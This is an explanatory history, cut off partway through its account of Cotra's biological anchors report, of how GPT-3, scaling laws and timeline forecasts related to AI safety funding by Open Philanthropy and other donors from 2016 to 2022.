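# How GPT-3 and scaling laws changed AI safety funders' timelines, 2020–2022

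## What AI safety funders expected before GPT-3

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. For most of its short history, the field has depended on a few wealthy donors, who had to decide how much to give without knowing when the systems they worried about would arrive.

In 2020 the research company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) much larger than its predecessors. OpenAI researchers also published formulas showing that such models improve predictably as they grow. Over the next two years several forecasters began to expect AI to transform the world sooner. One was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Far more money also became available for AI safety in this period, some from Open Philanthropy and some from new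 donors such as the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Whether better models shortened forecasts, and shorter forecasts led funders to respond, depends on the dates and on what the funders already believed. The largest funder explained in writing in 2016 why it cared about AI, and its reasons did not depend on expecting transformative AI soon.

### The funders of 2015–2019

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it and led it for many years. Two of its executives, Berger and Oehlsen, recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that it began work on AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists were engaged in the field.

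Open Philanthropy entered a tiny field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford at about $1 million each. Elon Musk was the other large donor. He supplied most of the money for a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and Open Philanthropy co-funded the programme's call for proposals. By 2016 Musk had turned his time and money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he knew of no other private funder of similar size. He mentioned individual donors, but thought they gave less or cared about different parts of the problem.

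Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the best known of the individual donors. He gave directly to MIRI and similar groups, and from 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed part of his money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017, pooled donations from many smaller donors and made small grants, often to individual researchers.

### Timelines, medians and kinds of AI

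A timeline is a person's or organisation's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. People often quote the median as shorthand for the whole distribution. Alex Lawsen complained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that people then discuss the timeline as if it were only that single date.

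In a timeline forecast, the level of AI being predicted matters as much as the date. Open Philanthropy usually forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Wikipedia in 2016 defined it as a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and other forecasters have used looser or stricter tests. Surveys of researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that these older terms all direct attention to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Transformative AI is a looser requirement, because a system that only speeds up a few important sciences could meet it. So a forecaster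 with consistent views may well expect transformative AI before AGI, and two people with different medians may not disagree if one is forecasting AGI and the other transformative AI.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It played little part in forecasting in 2016 but became central after 2020.

In an October 2024 guide to their key writings on AI, Open Philanthropy staff wrote that the organisation had no institutional view on AI and that staff often disagreed. A forecast from Open Philanthropy is therefore best read as its author's view, not the organisation's, although an author who also runs the organisation has more influence over its budget.

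### Karnofsky's 2016 forecast

Karnofsky was such an author. In May 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI and how likely he thought it was. The rough definition was AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed one listed three conditions, any of which would do:

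- AI that could carry out all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress how large a change this was, since other people apply "transformative" to much smaller ones.

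Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that such an investigation would give at least 1%. He gave no median, and in the companion post he called transformative AI "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

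He acknowledged that the evidence behind the 10% was thin. The survey he trusted most, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, implied a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 on the median answer and by 2034 on the mean, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He found little useful evidence in trends in measurable quantities. The most relevant work was about when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, which he thought revealed little about what AI could do. He relied mostly on long conversations with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined subjective view suggested a probability of 10% or more within 20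 years.

Karnofsky conceded that his three main advisers were close friends and early in their careers, that they were not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check his undocumented conversations. In the companion post, he also acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber". These are serious weaknesses in a forecast, but they matter less for a history of the funding, which concerns what the funder believed and whether it acted on that belief. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the estimate "felt very bold at the time".

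Four years before GPT-3, a forecast was already shaping priorities at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have been one of its focus areas even without the belief in a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive early, but that this belief was important to ranking the cause as highly as he planned to.

### Acting on the early tail

A funder might care much more about a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years than about the median forecast, partly because of what a grant can achieve. Karnofsky had earlier given weight to the argument that safety work done now will be useless because transformative AI will look so different from present systems. He came to think that this argument is much weaker if AI arrives within 20 years, since today's methods are then more likely to be relevant. He also considered 20 years urgent by the standards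 of philanthropy, which often takes a long time to build up a field. If AI comes late, other people will have decades to do the work, and probably more money.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a $1 million grant made today does 100 units of good if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, 10 units if it arrives between 20 and 40 years from now, and 1 unit if it arrives later or never. The funder supports anything worth more than 10 units per million. If the chances of these three outcomes are 10%, 40% and 50%, the grant is worth 0.10 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.50 × 1 = 14.5 units. The table compares this starting forecast with three others.

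| Forecast | Within 20 years | 20 to 40 years | Later or never | Median | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 10% | 40% | 50% | 40 years | 14.5 |
| Almost no early chance | 1% | 49% | 50% | 40 years | 6.4 |
| Earlier median, same early chance | 10% | 65% | 25% | about 32 years | 16.75 |
| Same median, larger early chance | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40 years | 23.5 |

The funder's median alone is not enough to predict its decision. Cutting the early chance to 1% leaves the median unchanged but drops the grant below the funder's bar. Doubling the early chance also leaves the median unchanged and raises the grant's value by 62%. Moving the median eight years earlier, with the early chance unchanged, raises the value by about 16% and doesn't change the decision, because the grant had already cleared the bar.

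The result depends on the weights. If a grant did the same good whenever AI arrived, no change of timeline would affect its value. The third forecast is also somewhat artificial, since new evidence that brings the median forward will usually raise the early probabilities too. Lawsen estimated that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI arriving before any given date by only a few percentage points. That is negligible for many decisions, but three extra points on an early chance of 10% is an increase of nearly a third. The example therefore shows only that a shorter median can leave a budget unchanged.

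There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy did reason in this way. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, challenged its staff to show that anyone with a median timeline shorter than 30 years had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. His account deserves some discount because it is a recollection offered in answer to a critic, but it agrees with what he wrote in 2016, when he had no later decisions to defend.

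His published probability of transformative AI arriving early also seems to have changed little after GPT-3. In 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The earlier "at least 10%" and the later "more than 10%" are both lower bounds, so his private estimate may have risen considerably without changing the published figure much. Others in the same circles wanted more emphasis on the chance of early arrival. The 2022 forum post *AGI x-risk timelines* argued that the deadline for preparation should be the year by which the probability reaches 10%, not the median.

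Beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive were only one limit on spending. In 2016 Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make, and he thought Open Philanthropy had too few staff for the amount of money it had. The "bet" on AI he announced that year was mainly a commitment of senior staff time. A higher probability of early AI would have strengthened the case for each grant, but it would not have increased the number of researchers available to fund.

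### Four explanations for the later money

Four explanations could account for the growth of AI safety funding between 2020 and 2022, and each predicts a different order of events.

GPT-3 and scaling laws may have changed funders' forecasts, and the forecasts may then have changed budgets. If so, people at a funder should have revised their timelines after GPT-3, and that funder's grants should have grown afterward. Growth before a published revision counts against this explanation but doesn't refute it, because people often change their minds months before they write anything down.

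GPT-3 may instead have affected budgets directly, since a donor who tries the model and finds it alarming does not need to revise their median timeline estimate before giving more. If so, funding would start to rise within months of mid-2020, before any forecasts were revised, and donors explaining their decisions would talk about what the models could do and say little about dates.

Alternatively, giving may have grown because the donors became richer. Moskovitz and Tuna held much of their wealth in technology shares and the founders of FTX held theirs in cryptocurrency, and both rose steeply in 2020 and 2021. If wealth explains the growth, giving should have risen across all the causes these donors supported, including AI, and fallen when asset prices fell, even if forecasters were shortening their timelines at the time.

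The last possibility is that the funder had already planned the growth. In that case, grants would have been rising before 2020, with no visible change in the trend at GPT-3, and the plan would appear in the funder's earlier documents. It does appear in Open Philanthropy's, at least in outline. In 2016 Karnofsky described the work as "laying the groundwork for future years" and warned that it could be a long time before he was recommending large amounts. He named no sums or dates, so this is evidence that Open Philanthropy intended to give more, but not of when or how much.

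These explanations can all be true. Wealth might determine how much a donor gives in total while a forecast determines the share that goes to AI, and a plan to expand might depend on both. The order of events can more easily rule out an explanation than establish one, since a grant made a month after a revised forecast was probably already being prepared before the revision.

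## Scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published formulas for estimating how well a language model would predict text before it was trained. GPT-3 tested the same formulas at a much larger scale. Together, the two results let forecasters estimate the cost of further progress, but only progress in predicting text. People who had read the same papers disagreed sharply about how much that progress would matter.

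### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that do come next get higher probabilities. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a long stretch of text and measured in nats. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because people's writing is never fully predictable.

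For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nearly all the models were Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. They ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers measured each model's loss on text held back from training.

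The loss fell as a power of each resource, so long as the other resources were not holding the model back:

- with N parameters and plenty of data, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076;
- with D tokens of data and a large enough model, it is proportional to D^−0.095;
- with training compute C, divided in the best way between model size and data, it is proportional to C^−0.050.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, provided the number of parameters stayed the same. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2. This made the result useful to forecasters, who could focus on the size of a future training run and ignore most details of its design.

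Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11% fall. The table uses the full formula, with the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number that a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric mean).

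| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

More compute always lowered the loss over the range tested, but each further 11% reduction took ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns for parameters and data, where doubling either lowers the loss by only a few percent.

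### Why they recommended larger models

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. For every tenfold increase, they recommended about five times as many parameters and only twice as much data.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, this looks odd beside the exponents. Ten times more data lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times more parameters lowers it by only 16%, so data would seem the better purchase. But those figures describe what happens when the other resource is unlimited. On a fixed budget, a bigger model leaves less compute for training it. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as the sum of two parts, one depending on the number of parameters N and the other on the number of training steps S:

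L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are constants. Ten times more steps removes 83% of the second part, whereas ten times more parameters removes only 16% of the first. A fairly short training run therefore removes most of the error that longer training can remove, and further compute helps more when it is used to add parameters. By the paper's figures, the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a big model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the level where it would settle. Compared with the usual practice of training a smaller model until its loss had almost settled, this took 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute.

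This advice was the best available in 2020, and it supported building much larger models as soon as someone would pay for them. Researchers at DeepMind revised it in 2022 in favour of more data.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their formulas had limits. They had no theory to explain the power laws, so they couldn't easily tell when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question. Kaplan and colleagues also showed that their formulas must eventually contradict each other, because the recommended amount of data grows so slowly that the compute law comes to imply a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but said that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

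"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. It suggested that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability, but did not test this.

People close to Open Philanthropy knew of this work early. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah, among others, for discussions and feedback on drafts. Cotra, who used the scaling laws in her 2020 report on timelines, had evidently been talking to the researchers before January. Dario Amodei, who with Olah had advised Karnofsky on his 2016 forecast, was an author of both the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper, and later founded the AI company Anthropic with several of his co-authors. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, could therefore have started to revise their views before the papers were published.

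### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, named GPT-3, had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. The models had almost the same design as GPT-2, and each trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia.

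Training compute can be estimated from these figures, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues chose to train large models on relatively few tokens because of the scaling laws. If anything they were cautious, since the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, taken literally, give an optimal size of very roughly 300 billion parameters for that budget, with about half as many tokens as GPT-3 used.

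Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude, and the loss departed at most slightly from the predicted power law. This was their paper's strongest result for forecasting, because the larger models followed a trend that Kaplan and colleagues had already published.

Most of the paper, however, is about in-context learning, which the scaling laws had not predicted. Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt, the text the model is given to continue, and left its parameters unchanged. To get a translation, they might write a few dozen English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue. They tested the model with no examples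 (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and several, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent on five of their tests. In the two question-answering rows, the best earlier system could look up passages of text, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory.

| Test | Task | No examples | Many examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
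| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a short story | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a story or set of instructions continues | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 set records on two of these tests and fell well short on the others. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on the reading comprehension tests RACE and QuAC. A filtering bug left parts of several tests in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, so some of the scores may be slightly too high. Brown and colleagues checked the overlaps and judged that they made little difference in most cases, including LAMBADA.

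Accuracy on TriviaQA rose smoothly with model size across all eight models. For LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples in front of them. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose steadily with size when the prompt contained no examples, and faster when it contained many. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at learning from the prompt.

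Few people outside the field noticed the GPT-3 paper when it came out in late May 2020 with no publicity campaign. Public interest grew only after OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to the model. Donors who were alarmed by trying GPT-3, rather than by forecasts, are therefore unlikely to have become alarmed before that summer.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, was one of the first to argue that GPT-3 mattered a great deal. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) gave the fullest case for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging existing kinds of neural network will by itself keep producing new and more general abilities.

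His argument begins with measurements showing that loss falls predictably as models grow. GPT-3 was far larger than any model before it and still followed this trend. He had expected the gains to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters.

He then argued that much larger models were affordable. He cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and thought models with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million. That was a lot for a university department but little for a government or a large company.

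Branwen next argued that a model that predicted text as well as people can would need to understand whatever people understand when they write it. A model that starts from nothing first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. These early lessons reduce the error quickly, while later ones are harder and reduce it by less. In Branwen's example, the model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about someone called Janelle who likes ice cream. Always getting this right would improve the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Still later, the model has to learn to avoid mistakes about cause and effect, about who is alive or dead, and about what one character in a story knows about another. Branwen concluded that the last small reductions in error are the most valuable.

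The remaining premise is that real models, trained on affordable amounts of data and compute, will reach that point. Branwen argued that networks learn whatever way of predicting their data is easiest. A small network with little data can do well by memorising. With enough varied text, memorising takes too much capacity, and the simplest way to predict sums is to learn arithmetic. He took in-context learning as a sign that this had begun, since nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it.

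No scaling law establishes this last step, from lower prediction error to general ability. The curves relate compute to the average loss over all tokens in the test text, which would fall whether a model used its extra capacity to reason better or to memorise more names and dates. The curves also don't show the loss at which a model could do scientific research or most people's jobs. A forecaster who wanted a date for transformative AI needed another source for that threshold, and Cotra used a comparison with biological brains.

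Branwen wrote that before GPT-3 he had never been convinced by the argument that predicting text perfectly would require intelligence. He compared it to a proof that some algorithm would be intelligent if run on a computer larger than the universe. He had feared that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that models might keep absorbing facts without ever starting to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that these fears were wrong, but the evidence came mainly from a single jump in size, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and he knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of where the new abilities would appear.

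Branwen mixed up units when he estimated the next jump. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% might bring. The 3.3 is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, while the 1.73 comes from a curve in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about 25%. The correction helps his case, since a thousand times more compute would then lower the loss by a slightly larger proportion than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. A more serious problem is that a thousand times GPT-3's compute is 3.6 million petaflop/s-days, far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail. Branwen allowed that returns might start to diminish more sharply, but he assumed they wouldn't when he estimated a loss of 1.24 nats.

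He also separated a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, researchers already have a suitable architecture and need only train it at greater scale. In the weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind, intelligence needs several different components that researchers still have to invent but can then scale up. The weak form would justify longer timelines, because nobody can use scaling curves to predict when researchers will invent those components.

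### The sceptical reading

The best-known criticism, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020), appeared within days of the paper. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist was a machine learning practitioner who greatly admired GPT-2 and had been using it to run a Tumblr account. The post's argument was that the real advance had been GPT-2, which showed how much a bigger Transformer could do, and that GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale.

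He was particularly doubtful about in-context learning. Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in the prompt to test arithmetic, and he asked what the fiftieth could teach a model that the first 49 had not. A model that can already add needs only an example or two to see that addition is wanted, and 50 sums won't teach addition to one that can't. He concluded that the examples mostly showed the model which task to do, which is useful but much less impressive than learning a new skill from the prompt.

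He also looked at the results for each test across all eight model sizes. Unlike the loss, the test scores had not improved smoothly. On many tests, including ANLI and most of the reading comprehension tests, he thought the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters, with GPT-3 still well behind fine-tuned models. On others, the scores varied too much to show a trend. The curves for translation and some common-sense tests looked more promising to him.

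A commenter called dxu read the same graphs differently. Arithmetic scores had stayed almost flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved rapidly. On the hardest round of ANLI, scores had looked like noise up to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. dxu argued that if abilities can appear suddenly, a flat curve is weak evidence that a larger model will fail. nostalgebraist replied that most of these jumps were indistinguishable from noise. Each test covered eight models and had no error bars, so the results could not settle the matter.

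Another commenter on the post said their confidence that language models could be scaled up further had risen from 60% to 90%. Their probability of being within five years of some sort of transformative AI had risen from about 20% to 30%. It makes sense that the first estimate changed more, because GPT-3 was strong evidence that scaling worked and weaker evidence about what it would lead to. They added that the paper had changed their gut feeling more than their probabilities, so published estimates may miss part of GPT-3's effect on people.

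A year later, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, disagreed with Branwen that models were getting smarter fast enough for scaling to matter soon. He accepted that the loss would keep falling, possibly to the limit set by the unpredictability of text, and that a model at that limit would have a large share of human abilities. But he argued that if most of what we call intelligence lies in the last tiny fraction of the loss, reaching it might take another 100 orders of magnitude of compute.

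He thought there was poor evidence for the enthusiasts' answer that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. On most tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt had done about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra parameters had added very little, and researchers could not tell which from prompting alone. He cited experiments by a writer called janus on translation from French, in which GPT-3 without examples often failed because it never attempted a translation. The examples helped by making the request clear. A larger model is better both at inferring what the user wants and at doing it, so a rise in few-shot scores overstates how much the skill itself has improved.

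nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. He found that larger models wrote for longer before producing something senseless, but that their failures were just as bad. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing. Brown and colleagues had reported that people found it hard to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. nostalgebraist thought such results came from averaging many passable texts with a few absurd ones.

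These objections weaken the claim that GPT-3 had acquired a new kind of intelligence more than they weaken the case for shorter timelines. Someone who had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% needed only to think continued scaling was somewhat more likely to produce it to raise that estimate, and nostalgebraist agreed that scaling would continue.

### How the predictions had fared by 2026

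Branwen was right that further scaling was feasible but wrong about how companies would respond to GPT-3. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. In May 2022, he reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling curves had still not bent, that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling.

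Branwen made new forecasts in that review and has since added notes on how they turned out. He had expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 changed that within months, and he calls this his most important wrong prediction. He had also expected large models to become robust to images designed to fool them, which he marked as unproven in a 2025 note. He expected them to learn continually while in use, and judges that research supports this but that developers don't do it in practice. He did better in the 2020 essay, where he sketched a model 100 times larger, trained on text, images and video and then by trial and error on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added a note that this had roughly come true. Branwen is judging his own forecasts, and some are vague enough to give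 him latitude, but he does record misses.

nostalgebraist also corrected himself. He had predicted in 2020 that people would always prefer fine-tuning to examples in a prompt. In a later comment on his own post, he admitted that he had not realised OpenAI seriously intended people to use its models through written instructions, and that the release of a product built on this had taken him by surprise. Writing instructions is now the normal way to use a language model. He was partly right even so, because developers first fine-tune those models to follow instructions.

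He also had to amend his view that abilities improve gradually. When he published the 2021 essay, he added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. dxu's reading of the GPT-3 graphs had therefore been more reasonable than he had thought at the time. He still held that the examples in a prompt mostly specify the task.

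His worst forecast, in the 2021 essay, was that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. He wrote that "little will come of it". By 2026 people were using language models to write complex software and work on research mathematics.

This is better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than anything Branwen had in 2020, but it doesn't settle the strong form, because the leading models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Their developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and have them work through a problem in writing before they answer. Branwen expected gains from such methods in his 2022 review, and nostalgebraist wrote in 2020 that Transformers would contribute to AGI only if people found better ways than few-shot prompting to draw on what the models know. The new training methods and the larger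 models arrived together, so their combined success doesn't show how far scale alone would have gone.

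## The biological anchors report and its 2050 median

Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a reference point for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, because scaling laws alone could not give a date. She estimated how much computation the brain performs, how much would be needed to train a model of similar power, and when anyone could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050.

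Cotra (2020) described *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her report on transformative AI (TAI), as a draft that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, whom she called Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. With its appendices, it runs to more than 200 pages, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

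Cotra made the definition of transformative AI measurable. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, she said she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She dated its arrival by the year in which a developer could first afford to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work. She accepted that transformative AI might come sooner, if several specialised models together had this effect, or later, if developers had the computers but lacked suitable training data.

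Filan asked Cotra why she had not extrapolated from what AI could already do. Cotra answered that nobody agrees on how to measure that. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and others that AI had solved vision, hearing, movement and language, so it was a couple of years away. Forecasters can at least count computation, which gives them a quantity to extrapolate.

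### From a brain to a training run

Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs very roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. The estimate follows if each signal counts as one to ten operations. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computing power, or 10^16 FLOP per second, because things that people design tend to start out less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are still bulkier than eyes and take more resources to make.

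She then estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. She based this on the number of operations neural networks perform per parameter, which is fairly steady.

Cotra next used scaling laws to estimate how much training data a model of that size would need. In her central estimate, the number of data points is 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. A transformative model would need about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. For a model of GPT-3's size, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion, more than five times the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used. She therefore expected data needs to grow much faster than under the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended only doubling the data for every fivefold increase in parameters.

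What counts as one data point depends on the task. For a language model it is a single token, because the model's prediction can be checked immediately against the real text. For a model that plays StarCraft it might be a ten-minute game, since the winner is known only at the end. A model practising college mathematics might work for an hour before checking its answer against the textbook's. Cotra called this interval the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience a model must process before it gets feedback on one training example. She measured it in subjective seconds, each about as much experience as a person processes in one second.

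Putting these together gives the compute needed for training:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length. Training with a horizon ten times longer takes ten times as much computation.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She thought it might be long because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Existing training methods are far less efficient, and she doubted that researchers could design a much better one by hand, so they might have to train models to be good at learning. Natural selection produced that ability in animals over generations, each lasting months or years, and the trials needed to train it into a model might be just as long.

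She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human overseers can reward a sensible early step without waiting to see how a project turns out. Developers can break a long chain of reasoning into short steps and train a model on those. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones, just as a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a full game, and still beat strong players.

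Cotra split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of 32 seconds, almost nine hours and one year. For the medium horizon, the central values multiply to 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her published median is 3 × 10^34, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions and not just their midpoints. In her model, this sevenfold difference changes the date by only about three years.

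### The six anchors and their weights

Three of Cotra's six anchors use this formula with the short, medium and long horizons. The other three start from different biological quantities.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied this figure by 1,000, mainly because neural networks need far more experience than children do.

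The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system roughly like a tiny worm's, which performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this totals 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor assumes a brain-sized model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched over small genomes that build large brains, so developers might similarly be able to search over small sets of parameters that define large models.

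| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that a company could perhaps already have built transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies had that much money, and none had done it. For the same reason, she assigned zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

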